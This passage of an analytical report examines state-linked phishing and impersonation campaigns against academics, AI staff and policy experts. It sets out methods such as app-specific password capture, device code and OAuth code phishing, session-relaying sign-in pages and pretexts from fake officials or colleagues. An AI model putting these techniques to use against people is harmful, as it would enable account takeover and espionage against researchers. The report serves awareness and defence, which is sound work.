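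The approach most like the one in 2021 came in April and May 2026. Suspected North Korean hackers posed as AI and cryptocurrency start-ups and asked developers to review their code, according to SC Media's *Suspected North Korean actors use fake coding assignments to steal crypto*. They sent other developers job offers with coding assignments. Most of the recipients worked for US organisations, in fields including technology, education and finance.

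These cases show that North Korean hackers already use shared code against people who build AI systems. They are much weaker evidence that North Korea is trying to steal AI research this way. Most of the reports list AI developers alongside cryptocurrency developers, and the hackers may target AI developers only because they are well paid and likely to own cryptocurrency. But a hacker looking for a cryptocurrency wallet could also copy or sell anything else on the computer.

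The deception can also be as elaborate as it was in 2021. Indicator's *I got inside a North Korean hiring scam* describes an operation that recruited freelancers who didn't know whom they were working for, much as the guest authors hadn't known who ran the research blog. One victim ran the malware despite having the skill to capture and examine it, and called it "beautiful, simple and clean".

The security company Trend Micro found that one North Korean group plants malicious code in infected developers' own projects, where it can infect other developers who work with those projects. Those developers don't have to trust a stranger to be infected. Asking their colleague whether the code is theirs wouldn't expose the malware, because the colleague would believe it was.

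## Russian approaches to Russia specialists

Star Blizzard, a Russian group that security companies also call COLDRIVER or SEABORGIUM, often approaches academics and former officials by posing as someone they already know. This lets it use an existing friendship rather than spend months building a reputation, as the North Korean hackers who posed as security researchers did. Other Russian hackers have recently persuaded experts to grant access to their accounts themselves, without using a fake sign-in page. These hackers' best-documented victim is Keir Giles, a British expert on Russia.

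### A colleague with a draft to review

NCSC's *Russian FSB cyber actor Star Blizzard continues worldwide spear-phishing campaigns*, an advisory that eight agencies from five countries issued in December 2023, describes how the group approaches its targets. The hackers search social media and professional networking sites to learn who a target knows. They then open a webmail account in the name of one of these contacts and usually write to the target's personal address, perhaps to avoid the security controls on an employer's network. They often start with harmless correspondence about a shared interest. In a 2022 example that The Record reproduced, the group posed as the head of an organisation and wrote to selected members.

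*Rivers of Phish* (2024), an investigation by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and the digital rights organisation Access Now, describes phishing attempts whose targets included Russian opposition figures in exile, staff of non-governmental organisations, and former officials and academics at US think tanks. The sender posed as a colleague, a funder or a US official and asked for comments on a draft article or grant proposal. Steven Pifer, a former US ambassador to Ukraine, heard from someone posing as another former ambassador he knew.

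The email often mentioned an attachment that wasn't there. Citizen Lab believes the hackers left it out on purpose. People often forget attachments, so the mistake makes the sender seem human, and a target who points it out has started a conversation. The hackers then sent a PDF that showed blurred text and a link to unlock it. The link led to a fake sign-in page. Citizen Lab didn't see this page, but victims' descriptions suggested a relay that captured the session as well as the password.

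Posing as an acquaintance is risky because the target can ask the real person. Citizen Lab argues that the hackers can tolerate being caught because the Russian government presumably protects them.

The Record's *Russian spies impersonating Western researchers in ongoing hacking campaign* describes similar approaches in early 2024. The pretexts included an opinion article about sanctions on Moscow and a draft of Ukraine's maritime security strategy. One victim sent back comments, so the hackers seem to have prepared a real text to go with the request.

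Giles was one of the targets and escaped partly by luck. He didn't read the emails until late in the day, when he had time to notice the unfamiliar address. He also knew that the supposed sender wouldn't normally lock a PDF with a password. Another impostor's address had a capital I in place of a lowercase L, which looks the same in many fonts. Several other researchers apparently lost control of their accounts. One stopped speaking to colleagues after learning that the article was a trap.

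Russian hackers may publish what they steal, which can embarrass even a scholar who has no secrets, for example by exposing unkind remarks about a funder. The British government holds Star Blizzard's parent agency responsible for hacking Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of the intelligence service MI6, and the Institute for Statecraft, a think tank that worked on countering Russian disinformation. Dearlove's private correspondence appeared online as part of a disinformation campaign, and the institute eventually closed after Russian and British media published its internal emails.

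In January 2023, NCSC described Star Blizzard only as based in Russia. By December, the eight agencies judged that the group was "almost certainly" subordinate to Centre 18 of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency.

To check that the 2024 emails came from this group, Citizen Lab consulted Microsoft, Proofpoint and the consultancy PwC, among others. Each independently confirmed that the activity matched its own records of Star Blizzard. Citizen Lab also found a second set of emails that used much the same pretext but different servers, and PDFs whose language was set to Russian instead of English. It concluded that another group had sent them. Its targets fitted Russian interests, but Citizen Lab did not attribute the group to any government.

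### Keir Giles and the false State Department official

On 22 May 2025, someone who called herself Claudie Weber and claimed to work at the US State Department invited Giles, a senior consulting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, to a private discussion with department staff. Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak (2025) reconstructed the exchange for Citizen Lab in *Same Sea, New Phish*, using material from Giles.

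Here the hackers posed as a government official rather than a scholar, but they still exploited a researcher's working habits. Officials often consult outside experts, and Giles was used to such invitations. The approach would work equally well on anyone whose research is relevant to policy.

Weber wrote from a Gmail account, in fluent English and during Washington office hours. She copied in four addresses at the State Department's real domain, one of them supposedly her own. The hackers had probably made these addresses up. The department's mail server apparently accepts messages to any address without returning an error, so replying to everyone didn't show whether the addresses existed. Charming Kitten used the same trick but had to create and run an email account for each colleague it copied in.

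Giles replied that he was interested but might not be free on the proposed date. Weber didn't press him. On 23 May, she suggested that he register for the department's platform for outside guests anyway, so that he could take part in future.

She later sent a PDF of instructions with official-looking markings and a revision history. The file contained no malware. The instructions were for Giles to create an app-specific password in his Google account and send it to her, supposedly to get into the State Department's system. The password actually let the hackers into his account.

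Giles had some trouble following the instructions, and at one point he completed them with an account the hackers apparently didn't want. Weber said she had consulted her IT team, and she asked him for screenshots from his work and personal accounts. He was now helping the hackers solve their technical problems. Eventually he sent them several passwords for more than one account.

The exchange ran to more than ten emails. Satter and Pearson, who reviewed them for Reuters, say it lasted nearly two weeks, while Citizen Lab refers to several weeks. Both may be right, because the hackers kept writing after they had gained access. CyberScoop's *Unusually patient suspected Russian hackers pose as State Department in ‘sophisticated’ attacks* reports that they were still writing to Giles after he announced the hack on social media in mid-June, blaming technical difficulties and asking him to bear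 with them.

### Why the second factor did not help

An app-specific password is a code that lets one program into an account without a second factor. The account's owner creates it, and at Google it has 16 random characters. Such codes exist because some older mail programs can send a password but can't handle a texted code or an app prompt. Anyone who has the code can keep reading the owner's email until somebody cancels it.

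Giles created the codes on Google's own site, so checking the address bar would only have reassured him. A passkey or security key would not have blocked the sign-in either, because the site was genuine. Google's Advanced Protection Program, a stricter setting for people at high risk, does block these codes.

The Record's *Takeover of British Russia expert’s email accounts used novel phishing tactic* quotes Giles comparing app-specific passwords to an open window beside a well-locked front door. Google replied that there was "no vulnerability" and that people should protect these codes like any other password. The feature did work as designed, but Giles also has a point, because many people have never heard of app-specific passwords and would not guess that one gives access to a whole mailbox.

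Google says it notifies account owners whenever someone creates such a code, to make sure they intended it. Giles complained that he got no alert about the risks. The notice Google describes might not have stopped him, because he did intend to create the code but was mistaken about what it was for.

### Discovery and attribution

Google discovered the intrusion when it flagged a suspicious sign-in to one of the accounts on 4 June, 13 days after the first email. It later locked the affected accounts and disabled Weber's. Giles then asked Citizen Lab for help. Reuters found no trace of Weber or the colleagues she had copied in.

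Giles told Reuters that he could see no red flag even in retrospect. That seems a little generous to the hackers, since Weber used Gmail for official business and asked him to send her a password. But the copied-in addresses helped explain away the Gmail account, and the PDF disguised what the password did. Citizen Lab advises checking with the person by another route, such as a call to their workplace, before sharing anything from an account or changing its settings.

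Giles warned his contacts and agreed to let Citizen Lab publish the details. He told CyberScoop that in 2024 the hackers had targeted him through other people's accounts, and that the owners had been too embarrassed to discuss it, which limited what anyone could do about the attacks. He said the hackers would have been disappointed if they were hoping for secrets, but he expected them to leak his emails with forgeries mixed in.

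Google's analysts could see more than Giles could, including sign-ins to other victims' accounts. In *What's in an ASP?*, Roncone and Shields (2025) attributed the attack to a group "likely" working for the Russian state. They linked the group to APT29 with only low confidence. The US and British governments attribute APT29 to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Citizen Lab repeated Google's attribution without making its own. Russia's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to Reuters.

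*Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp* (Paganini, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Google had moderate confidence that the group was part of APT29. If so, the hackers who fooled Giles in 2025 worked for a different agency from those who failed the year before.

The group usually approaches fewer than five people at a time. Google's analysts told CyberScoop that the method takes too long to repeat on a large scale. Within weeks of the publicity, the hackers were again writing to people who had answered them before, still posing as State Department employees. The instructions they sent in October 2025 had the same screenshots as those from June.

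### Meeting codes and conference registrations

Russian hackers use several other ways to get experts to grant access. One is device code phishing, which exploits a sign-in method for televisions and other devices that can't show an ordinary sign-in page. The device displays a short code, and the owner types it into a page on a phone or computer to sign the device in. An attacker can start this process on their own machine and send the code to a target, perhaps as the code for joining a meeting. When the target enters it on Microsoft's real site and passes the second factor as usual, the attacker's machine is signed in to the target's account.

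Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes hackers who phished their targets with fake invitations to online meetings. The targets included universities and non-governmental organisations. Microsoft at first had moderate confidence that the group served Russian interests. By July, Microsoft (2026) was treating it as part of APT29.

Hackers also used device code phishing while posing as staff of the State Department and prominent research institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Target Microsoft 365 Accounts with Device Code Phishing*. The security company Volexity, which first saw these attacks in January 2025, considered them more effective than most spear-phishing.

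The pretexts can closely resemble Kimsuky's. Briefly's *Russia-Linked Hackers Use Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing for Account Takeovers* quotes Proofpoint on a group active since September 2025. The group writes from hijacked accounts about the target's area of expertise and arranges a fictitious meeting or interview. It then sends the target a link to the supposed questions, with a code to enter before reading them.

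In another variant, the target signs in on a genuine page and sends the hackers the code that Microsoft then generates, which normally gives an approved program access to the account. Help Net Security's *Attackers phish OAuth codes, take over Microsoft 365 accounts* reports that hackers used such codes to connect their own devices to victims' accounts and download email. They had to talk each target through the process individually. SC Media reports that one group posed as European diplomats, while another sent fake conference invitations from a hacked Ukrainian government account and followed up on WhatsApp.

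Conferences are a convenient pretext because people expect to register online. Cyber Security News' *Russian Hackers Spoof European Events in Targeted Phishing Attacks* reports that Volexity found fake registration sites for real events, including the Belgrade Security Conference. In May 2026, hackers imitated the GLOBSEC security forum. Paganini reports that their form asked guests to choose a wine for a nonexistent dinner, then showed them a device code to enter. The hackers had forgotten to remove a reference to embassy security from an earlier version. When Google flagged the page, they revised it within days and blamed technical difficulties.

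Google links these hackers to APT29 too, but tracks them separately from the group that targeted Giles and considers them less skilled and less careful. Later that month, the hackers wrote to US academics, diplomats and Russia researchers about a supposed summit app, which installed malware that stole saved passwords.

They also made pages that persuaded people to link their WhatsApp accounts to the hackers' device, supposedly to join a secure call. If visitors chose the call and allowed the page to use their camera and microphone, the hackers recorded them. Star Blizzard has also turned to WhatsApp, as SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Caught Spear-Phishing with QR Codes, WhatsApp Groups* describes. Although many of its web domains had been seized, the group was still active in September 2026, when Microsoft reported that the group had refined its phishing.

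The hackers behind the GLOBSEC page can also reach targets without a persona. Since May 2026, Microsoft has seen them tamper with guest Wi-Fi, mainly at hotels, and the security company ReliaQuest has seen the same at conference centres. From mid-July, some guests who tried to get online reached a page that might tell them to enter a device code on Microsoft's real site. People expect to sign in to something when they join unfamiliar Wi-Fi, so the request may not seem suspicious. ReliaQuest thinks the hackers want corporate travellers' accounts, but a researcher at a conference could easily be on the same network.

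Employers may see little of this. Google found that the hackers often target personal accounts and probably make first contact through encrypted messaging apps, which a university's security staff can't monitor.

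## Approaches to AI researchers and AI policy experts linked to China

In 2024, hackers linked to China sent malware to OpenAI staff, probably in search of technical information. In 2026, another group linked to China tried to get into the accounts of AI policy experts, apparently to learn where US policy was heading.

### Malware for OpenAI staff

In May 2024, fewer than ten people received an AI-themed email with a malicious attachment from a free account. Proofpoint's *Artificial Sweetener* reported that all of them seemed to be directly connected to one leading US AI organisation, which Proofpoint didn't name. The sender mentioned an AI tool and wanted to reach "technical personnel". Almost all the addresses the group used in this and earlier campaigns appeared to be public.

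Proofpoint also wrote that the campaign targeted organisations in academia, industry and government, but did not explain how this fits with a focus on a single organisation. Perhaps some recipients worked at universities or public agencies and collaborated with that organisation.

That October, OpenAI disclosed that hackers had sent such emails to its employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) explains that the sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a document listing what looked like ChatGPT error messages. Meanwhile, the malware would have given the hackers control of the computer, letting them take screenshots and copy data.

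Posing as a ChatGPT user took far less work than posing as a professor or journalist. ChatGPT had many millions of users, so the hackers didn't have to impersonate a specific person or build a reputation, and an employee who looked up the sender would not have expected to find much. The file also suited the request, since people often attach evidence when they report a fault. The main oddity was that a customer with a technical problem had written to individual employees instead of the support desk.

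OpenAI and Proofpoint were almost certainly describing the same emails. The attachment has the same name in both accounts, and OpenAI's picture of the email came from Proofpoint. OpenAI learned of the attack from what it calls a credible source, whose security team had seen the emails. That source may well have been Proofpoint.

OpenAI then contacted the employees it believed the hackers had targeted and found that its existing security controls had kept the emails out of their work inboxes. The hackers had also written to personal addresses, which a company's mail filters don't normally protect. OpenAI describes the attempts as failures but doesn't explain what happened to the emails sent to those addresses.

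The link to China was fairly weak. The malware was a customised version of an old program that Chinese-speaking hackers often use. Cisco Talos had found signs in 2023 that the people using this version worked in Chinese, and Proofpoint found the same signs in the group's earlier campaigns. Proofpoint had no further evidence. Hackers who speak Chinese may work for the Chinese government, for a company or for themselves. OpenAI called the group "suspected China-based", but it relied on the credible source's assessment, so this isn't independent confirmation.

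Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, although it couldn't tie them to a specific state objective with high confidence. It noted an 8 May Reuters report on US efforts to limit Chinese access to the technology. That report is very unlikely to have prompted the attack, because Proofpoint first saw the malicious files the same day. The hackers may have been reacting to earlier restrictions, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

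Journalists mostly treated the case as an attempt to steal technology. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) called AI workers prime targets for hackers seeking trade secrets. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had revived fears about Beijing's interest in leading US AI companies. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is the email's wording and choice of recipients. The group's other known targets included a US telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body, so it did not specialise in AI.

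OpenAI investigated and found that people using the same servers as the hackers also had ChatGPT accounts. They had asked ChatGPT which subjects would interest government employees, what to call attachments so that filters wouldn't block them, and how to reword a recruitment message. OpenAI banned the accounts. It judged that the answers had given the hackers only information they could have found in public sources.

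### A false congressman during the trade talks

Around the time US and Chinese officials were negotiating over tariffs in Sweden in July 2025, people involved in US trade policy received emails from someone posing as John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman from Michigan. Moolenaar chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, so he had an obvious reason to consult them.

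SecureWorld's *China-Linked APT41 Targets U.S. Trade Policy Stakeholders in Cyber Espionage* (2025) reports that the committee said the emails delivered malware. The recipients included US government agencies, business groups, law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) reports that the committee confirmed the attack on 8 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* revealed it.

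The impostor asked for information about possible sanctions against Beijing, according to an account on the website of the House Select Committee on the CCP. A recipient who answered in detail would have helped the hackers even without opening a file. The request also made an attachment seem natural, since people who ask for comments on a policy usually send a document with the request.

Proofpoint had seen the same group, which it calls TA415, at work throughout July and August. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Proofpoint as saying that the hackers also posed as the U.S.-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China. Most of the targets worked on US–China relations, trade or economic policy, and some were at think tanks and academic organisations.

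A trade scholar may receive real requests from both a congressional committee and a business council, which would approach China differently. By posing as both, the hackers could appeal to people who want tougher measures against Beijing and people who want more trade. Proofpoint doesn't report whether they matched the personas to the targets this way.

The attribution is firmer than in the OpenAI case. Hipolito (2025) notes in *Chinese cyber group targets US policy bodies during trade talks* that TA415 is a well-known group with several other names, including APT41, Brass Typhoon and Wicked Panda. The House committee also blamed APT41. The committee campaigns against Beijing's influence and was involved in the case, so its attribution alone would be weaker evidence, but Proofpoint, which tracks the group for commercial reasons, reached the same conclusion.

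SecurityWeek reports that TA415 works as a government contractor under the name Chengdu 404 Network Technology and has ties to other contractors, including i-Soon. Investigators have also linked the Moolenaar emails to a group with ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Security companies don't usually identify the hackers' employer. But the company's name doesn't show who ordered these emails or who read the results, because a contractor can have more than one client.

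Proofpoint found the timing notable because economic relations between the United States and China were changing quickly. That would explain why the hackers targeted trade specialists, some of whom might know what the US government would accept. By the following July, other hackers were using similar pretexts to approach AI specialists, including people who work on export controls.

### TA419's invitations to AI policy experts

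TA419, the Chinese group that Proofpoint made public in October 2026, had been phishing people at think tanks, universities, defence contractors and law firms since at least April 2025. It was interested in defence, energy and foreign policy. Some of its web domains imitated organisations such as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, and the World Economic Forum, according to *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026). Others imitated the office of Japan's defence minister, according to *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026).

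Proofpoint regards the approaches to AI experts as an extension of the hackers' earlier work. AI had become part of the foreign and defence policy they already tracked, so they may not have been looking for AI specialists in particular.

The first known approach of this kind came in February 2026. TA419 posed as a senior employee of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote to an AI policy analyst at a US think tank to ask for feedback on the US military's use of Claude. Otto describes this as a highly controversial subject at the time.

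The pretext was well chosen, because Anthropic had good reason to want outside opinions on the dispute and an AI policy analyst would probably have had one. The analyst could also have looked up the supposed sender and found a real person in a suitable job. Chinese officials might have learned how people in Washington expected the dispute to end, even from a reply that contained no secrets. Otto doesn't report whether the analyst replied.

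The main campaign began on 8 July. The hackers first posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House office that advises the president on science and technology. They later posed as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. Mascellino describes invitations to sit on an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" and to help with a report on AI export controls for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. The hackers had made up both projects.

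Both women were believable organisers of such projects. Recipients would not expect a former official to write from a government address, so an unfamiliar address was less likely to worry them. The invitations also promised influence, which policy experts want and are used to being offered. Kimsuky, by contrast, often offers a few hundred dollars for a paper.

The invitations were harmless. Only people who replied got a link, which supposedly led to more information. It was a shortened web address, which hides the name of the site it leads to. The link sent visitors through several websites to what looked like a page on OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service. On top of that page, the hackers displayed the false browser window mentioned earlier, which asked for a Microsoft sign-in. Unlike a real window, it could not be dragged past the edge of the browser.

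The hackers used adversary-in-the-middle phishing to capture the victim's session despite the second factor. According to Mascellino, the sign-in also passed conditional access checks, the extra rules an employer can set for its accounts.

TA419 had built the page from a freely available program and added a component that tracked how far each victim had got. It also ticked the "Keep me signed in" box so that the stolen session would last longer. A Microsoft 365 account usually holds files as well as email, so the hackers could have used one session to read a policy expert's drafts and the emails about them.

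### What Alex Engler did

Alex Engler, the former White House official whom Reuters identified as a target, saw through the false Parker by asking others in the field about the invitation. This worked partly because US AI policy is a small field, so some of Engler's colleagues would probably have heard if Parker had really been setting up an advisory committee. This check might be less useful to a junior researcher with few contacts, or when the supposed project is confidential.

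Parker told Reuters that Engler was one of two people who had received suspicious messages sent in her name in early July. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets. The others may have heard from the fake Crebo-Rediker, or received an email from the fake Parker and never mentioned it to her.

Nobody has publicly named a compromised account. Otto points out that Proofpoint neither identified victims nor said whether the hackers had got into any accounts. The lack of reported break-ins is weak evidence that the campaign failed. If there were nine targets, each with the same 8 per cent chance of giving up a password as the professors in the Mabna campaign, the hackers would have had a 53 per cent chance of getting into at least one account. At the 15 per cent rate seen among the targets in the Human Rights Watch case, the chance would be 77 per cent. Those rates come from other groups using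 other methods, so we can't use them to work out how TA419 did, but they do show that hackers can write to very few people and still have a good chance of success.

### How firmly the evidence points to China

Proofpoint calls TA419 "China-aligned", but Otto notes that the company did not directly link the group to the Chinese government. Unlike with TA415, it did not name an agency or contractor. According to Mascellino, Proofpoint's report was the first public one on TA419.

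Greig's news article went further than Proofpoint did by referring to government-backed groups that allegedly targeted AI companies. The targets Proofpoint described worked at universities, think tanks and law firms, on subjects such as AI regulation and national AI strategy. The hackers did pose as an Anthropic employee, but using a company's name is different from attacking the company.

The choice of targets fits China's interest in US export controls, which restrict its access to advanced chips. Mascellino also mentions the dispute over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. The White House and several US AI companies have accused China of doing this with American models. Experts who advise on how to respond might know about new restrictions before the public does.

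Parker found the allegation against China plausible, given the two countries' competition over AI. She cautioned that the hackers may not have been after people's policy plans. Her opinion is informed, but she had no technical evidence about who was behind the emails, so it supports the idea that China had a motive more than the idea that China was responsible.

Other Chinese hackers target policy researchers too, sometimes in much larger campaigns. In March 2026, Cisco Talos investigated spear-phishing of academics, think tanks and civil society groups in Taiwan. Greig reports that Talos found the same hackers had affected or targeted 16 organisations in eight Asian countries, and counted about 350 infected devices. The hackers used legislative documents, news about the Trump administration and invitations that imitated real events as lures. They targeted government bodies as well as scholars,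 and AI does not seem to have been their main interest.

### A false student at Stanford

Some suspected Chinese approaches to researchers involve no hacking. *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford*, published in May 2025 by the student newspaper The Stanford Review, describes one in which a man calling himself Charles Chen posed as a Stanford student on social media and contacted several real students.

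The newspaper focuses on a student it calls Anna, who was researching China. Chen first asked her about networking and then whether she spoke Mandarin. He sent her videos of Americans who had become famous in China, encouraged her to visit Beijing and offered to pay for the trip. To prove he could afford it, he sent screenshots of a bank balance. He also mentioned details about her that she had never told him.

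Chen advised Anna to stay in China for between 24 and 144 hours, which he said was short enough to avoid scrutiny of her visa. He wanted her to talk to him only on the Chinese version of WeChat, a messaging app that the Chinese authorities monitor. Finally, he asked her in a public comment on one of her posts to delete her screenshots of their conversations. Anna consulted espionage experts and went to the authorities.

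TA419 wanted a signed-in session it could use immediately, while Chen seemed to want a relationship and was willing to spend money on it. A student with no secrets may still be worth pursuing because she could later work for a government, think tank or technology company. In Beijing, she would also have been within reach of the Chinese authorities.

The claim that Chen was not a Stanford student is the best-supported part of the story. According to the newspaper, the authorities investigated and found that he had no connection with the university and had posed as a student for years, slightly changing his name and persona. They also found that nearly all his targets were women who studied subjects related to China.

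It is less certain that Chen worked for Chinese intelligence. The experts who helped Anna thought he was probably an agent of the Ministry of State Security, but the newspaper does not name them or explain how they reached this view. It still calls him a CCP agent in its opening sentence, as if this were a fact.

Elsa Johnson, who co-wrote the article, was also a target. The College Fix reports that Chen's approach to her on Instagram prompted the investigation. The article doesn't mention this. Johnson's experience closely resembles Anna's, including the screenshots, so Anna may be a pseudonym for Johnson, in which case the two accounts don't corroborate each other.

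Johnson testified to a House committee in March 2026. She said the FBI had told her that Chen had no affiliation with Stanford and had contacted at least ten female students since 2020. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Spies 'Targeted US College Women For Years'* presents the link to the Ministry of State Security as Johnson's own belief. But Citizen Portal's *Stanford student tells House panel she was targeted by suspected Chinese agent*, a machine-written summary of the hearing, reports that the FBI told her the link was likely.

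If the summary is right, the attribution is much stronger, but the public has still heard it only from Johnson. The FBI has made no public statement on the specifics, according to IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Claims Chinese Communist Party Spies Targeted Her*. Johnson also testified that she received intimidating calls and threatening emails after publishing the article.

The case has little direct connection with AI. The students Chen is known to have contacted worked on China, and Johnson was studying Chinese industry and military tactics. Separately, anonymous faculty members told the newspaper that civilians were gathering information at Stanford for the Chinese authorities, particularly in AI and robotics. That may be true, but Chen's messages to students who worked on China are not evidence for it.

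The article draws on interviews with more than a dozen people, most of them anonymous because, according to the article, they feared retaliation. That is a reasonable ground for withholding names, but it means readers cannot check the wider claims. The article is also inconsistent about Chinese students. It argues that a 2017 Chinese law leaves them no choice but to cooperate with the state, then cites an expert who says that some resist by handing over as little as possible.

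A reply in The Stanford Review urged the authors to use precise language, since espionage is a serious crime. The authors had explained that they meant "spying" in the everyday sense, not the legal one, but their headline used the word "espionage." The reply also argued that Stanford was well ahead of many other universities in studying Chinese interference.

Stanford University said in its *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025) that it was looking into the reports and did no classified or secret research. This is limited reassurance, since Charles Chen's targets didn't need classified material to interest him. The *Stanford Review* later added a note that Chen was a fictitious profile and that the name did not refer to any current or former student.

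### Recruiters with questions

Governments have issued better-supported warnings about approaches that don't involve hacking. In 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that Chinese military intelligence was using fake recruiters. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* reports that the recruiters work through cover companies on LinkedIn and other job sites. They look for officials and military staff, as well as academics and journalists who might have access to privileged information.

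A recruiter can ask questions that would seem strange coming from a fellow scholar. Candidates expect to explain what they work on, whom they know and what they have access to, and they may exaggerate to get the job. If the recruiter offers paid consulting work, the questions can become more specific with each report. Researchers also have a reason to hide the conversation from their employer, since few people want a manager to know they are job hunting.

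The House select committee has publicised another case from 2026, in which a Mr Chen seemed most interested in how people close to power in Washington saw China's intentions. He asked whether the Americans had a plan in case Beijing brought back its controls on rare earths, the metals used in electronics and weapons. Chen is a very common surname, so it doesn't suggest a connection with the persona at Stanford. His questions resemble those Kimsuky sends to experts on North Korea.

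### Beijing's denials

China's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about TA419. Beijing has repeatedly denied conducting cyberespionage and accuses the United States of hacking Chinese targets. In November 2025 Anthropic accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of using its models in their attacks. China's foreign ministry replied that the company had no evidence and that the Chinese government opposes hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

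The complaint about evidence is partly justified in these cases. Proofpoint published technical details that other security companies can compare with their own data, but outsiders can't check its full list of targets, which is an important part of its argument. In the OpenAI case, the public evidence is mainly about the hackers' language and tools. The Stanford attribution relies on unnamed experts and on what one student says the FBI told her.

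Beijing has issued general denials, but it has not explained who else would have wanted to know about sanctions against China during the tariff talks, or why a group with TA415's methods would have asked. The denials are little help in deciding who sent the emails, because a government that had ordered them would probably deny it too.

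## What the cases share, and why public AI labs are exposed

The table compares the main cases by who the hackers claimed to be, what they asked for, how they meant the attack to end and what they probably wanted.

| Hackers | Persona | Request | Ending | Probable aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mabna Institute (Iran) | Professor at another university | Read some related articles | False university sign-in page | Academic literature, to use and to sell |
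| Kimsuky (North Korea) | Journalist, scholar or conference organiser | Answer questions, write a paper or review a draft | Elicitation, false sign-in page or malware | Expert opinion and mailboxes |
| Charming Kitten (Iran) | Scholar or cybersecurity employee | Join a conference or video meeting | False sign-in page, sometimes asking for the second factor too | Mailboxes and contacts |
| Diamond Sleet (North Korea) | Security researcher | Work together on a software flaw | Malware in shared code or on a blog | Unpublished flaws and exploits |
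| Star Blizzard (Russia) | Colleague or acquaintance | Comment on a draft | False sign-in page | Mailboxes, sometimes for publication |
| Group that deceived Keir Giles (probably Russia) | US State Department official | Register for a guest platform | Password that the target creates and hands over | Mailboxes |
| Group that wrote to OpenAI staff (suspected China) | ChatGPT user | Help with error messages | Malware | Unpublished information about generative AI |
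| TA415 (China) | Congressman or business council | Comment on a draft law or attend a briefing | Malware | US trade policy |
| TA419 (China) | Former official, economist or Anthropic employee | Join an AI policy project or give feedback | Relayed sign-in | US AI policy |

Analysts inferred most of these aims from the choice of targets. The law firm Paul Hastings, in its briefing for companies, *Chinese Cyber Actors Impersonate House Committee Chair*, describes the common thread as "credibility and access". In each case the hackers posed as someone with an ordinary reason to write, and the dangerous step looked like part of something the target had already agreed to do or did every week.

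The cases differ most in scale. The Mabna hackers targeted more than 100,000 accounts, mainly to get library logins, while TA419 targeted fewer than ten people to find out what those particular people knew.

Some hackers want a target's opinion and others want access to an account, but they can pursue both with one email. SecurityWeek reports that in July 2025 TA415 invited people to a closed-door briefing on US relations with China and Taiwan, then asked for feedback on a draft sanctions law. The emails linked to password-protected archives, so the hackers could gain from a reply, an opened file or both.

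Most of the known targets worked on policy. The clearest exceptions are the security researchers, the OpenAI staff and the Israeli computer scientists. The hackers asked policy experts for their views, and asked technical people to look at something such as code or an error message, or to join a meeting. A public AI lab (a university, government or publicly funded institute that builds, tests or studies advanced AI models) may employ both kinds of people. Its policy staff may hear from TA419 first, because Proofpoint expects the group to keep impersonating real experts, according to Mascellino.

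### Does open research help the hackers?

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, written for the US research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) think that a culture of openness and collaboration may make AI researchers more susceptible to requests that look like professional interest. They base this judgement on interviews, published cases and a workshop with 20 experts, but nobody measured the effect. The judgement also covers researchers at private companies, so it doesn't show that public labs are more exposed. The argument is easier to assess one habit at a time.

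Publishing contact details and research interests helps an attacker. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a collection of 14,672 machine-written spear-phishing emails based on 681 public profiles, about 22 per profile. But private companies don't hide their staff very well either, since most of the addresses in the OpenAI campaign were public. A lab that took down its staff pages would inconvenience honest correspondents and might only slow the hackers down.

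Researchers also feel obliged to answer strangers, but so do many other people. In *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth sent more than 1,200 university students a message from an invented person with a link to party pictures. Twenty per cent of those who got it by email clicked the link, compared with 42.5 per cent on Facebook. The students had no professional duty to open it, and the most common reason they gave for clicking was curiosity.

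Researchers can't ignore every unexpected attachment from outsiders the way a bank clerk can, because they would miss applications from students, requests to review papers and questions from reporters. A company can send outsiders to a press office or support desk, but when a university lab releases a free tool, the person who wrote it is often the only one who supports it. A request for help like the one OpenAI's staff received would have seemed routine at such a lab.

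In a small field, someone who mentions the right people and papers can pass for a member. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI systems are so complicated that an impostor can easily find a plausible reason to ask technical questions. Most new AI papers are free to read, so an outsider can pick up the vocabulary quickly. But a small field also makes impostors easier to expose, as happened with TA419.

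Personal accounts and devices are a more serious weakness. Researchers may keep copies of code, notes and documents on their own machines, which nobody else monitors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that remote work removes informal checks, such as asking a colleague in the corridor whether they really sent an email. Their framework has five levels of security and bans personal devices for AI research only from the third level up, so some companies presumably allow them too. A company can issue laptops and insist on their use, but a university would find that harder with students, visitors and collaborators who bring their own.

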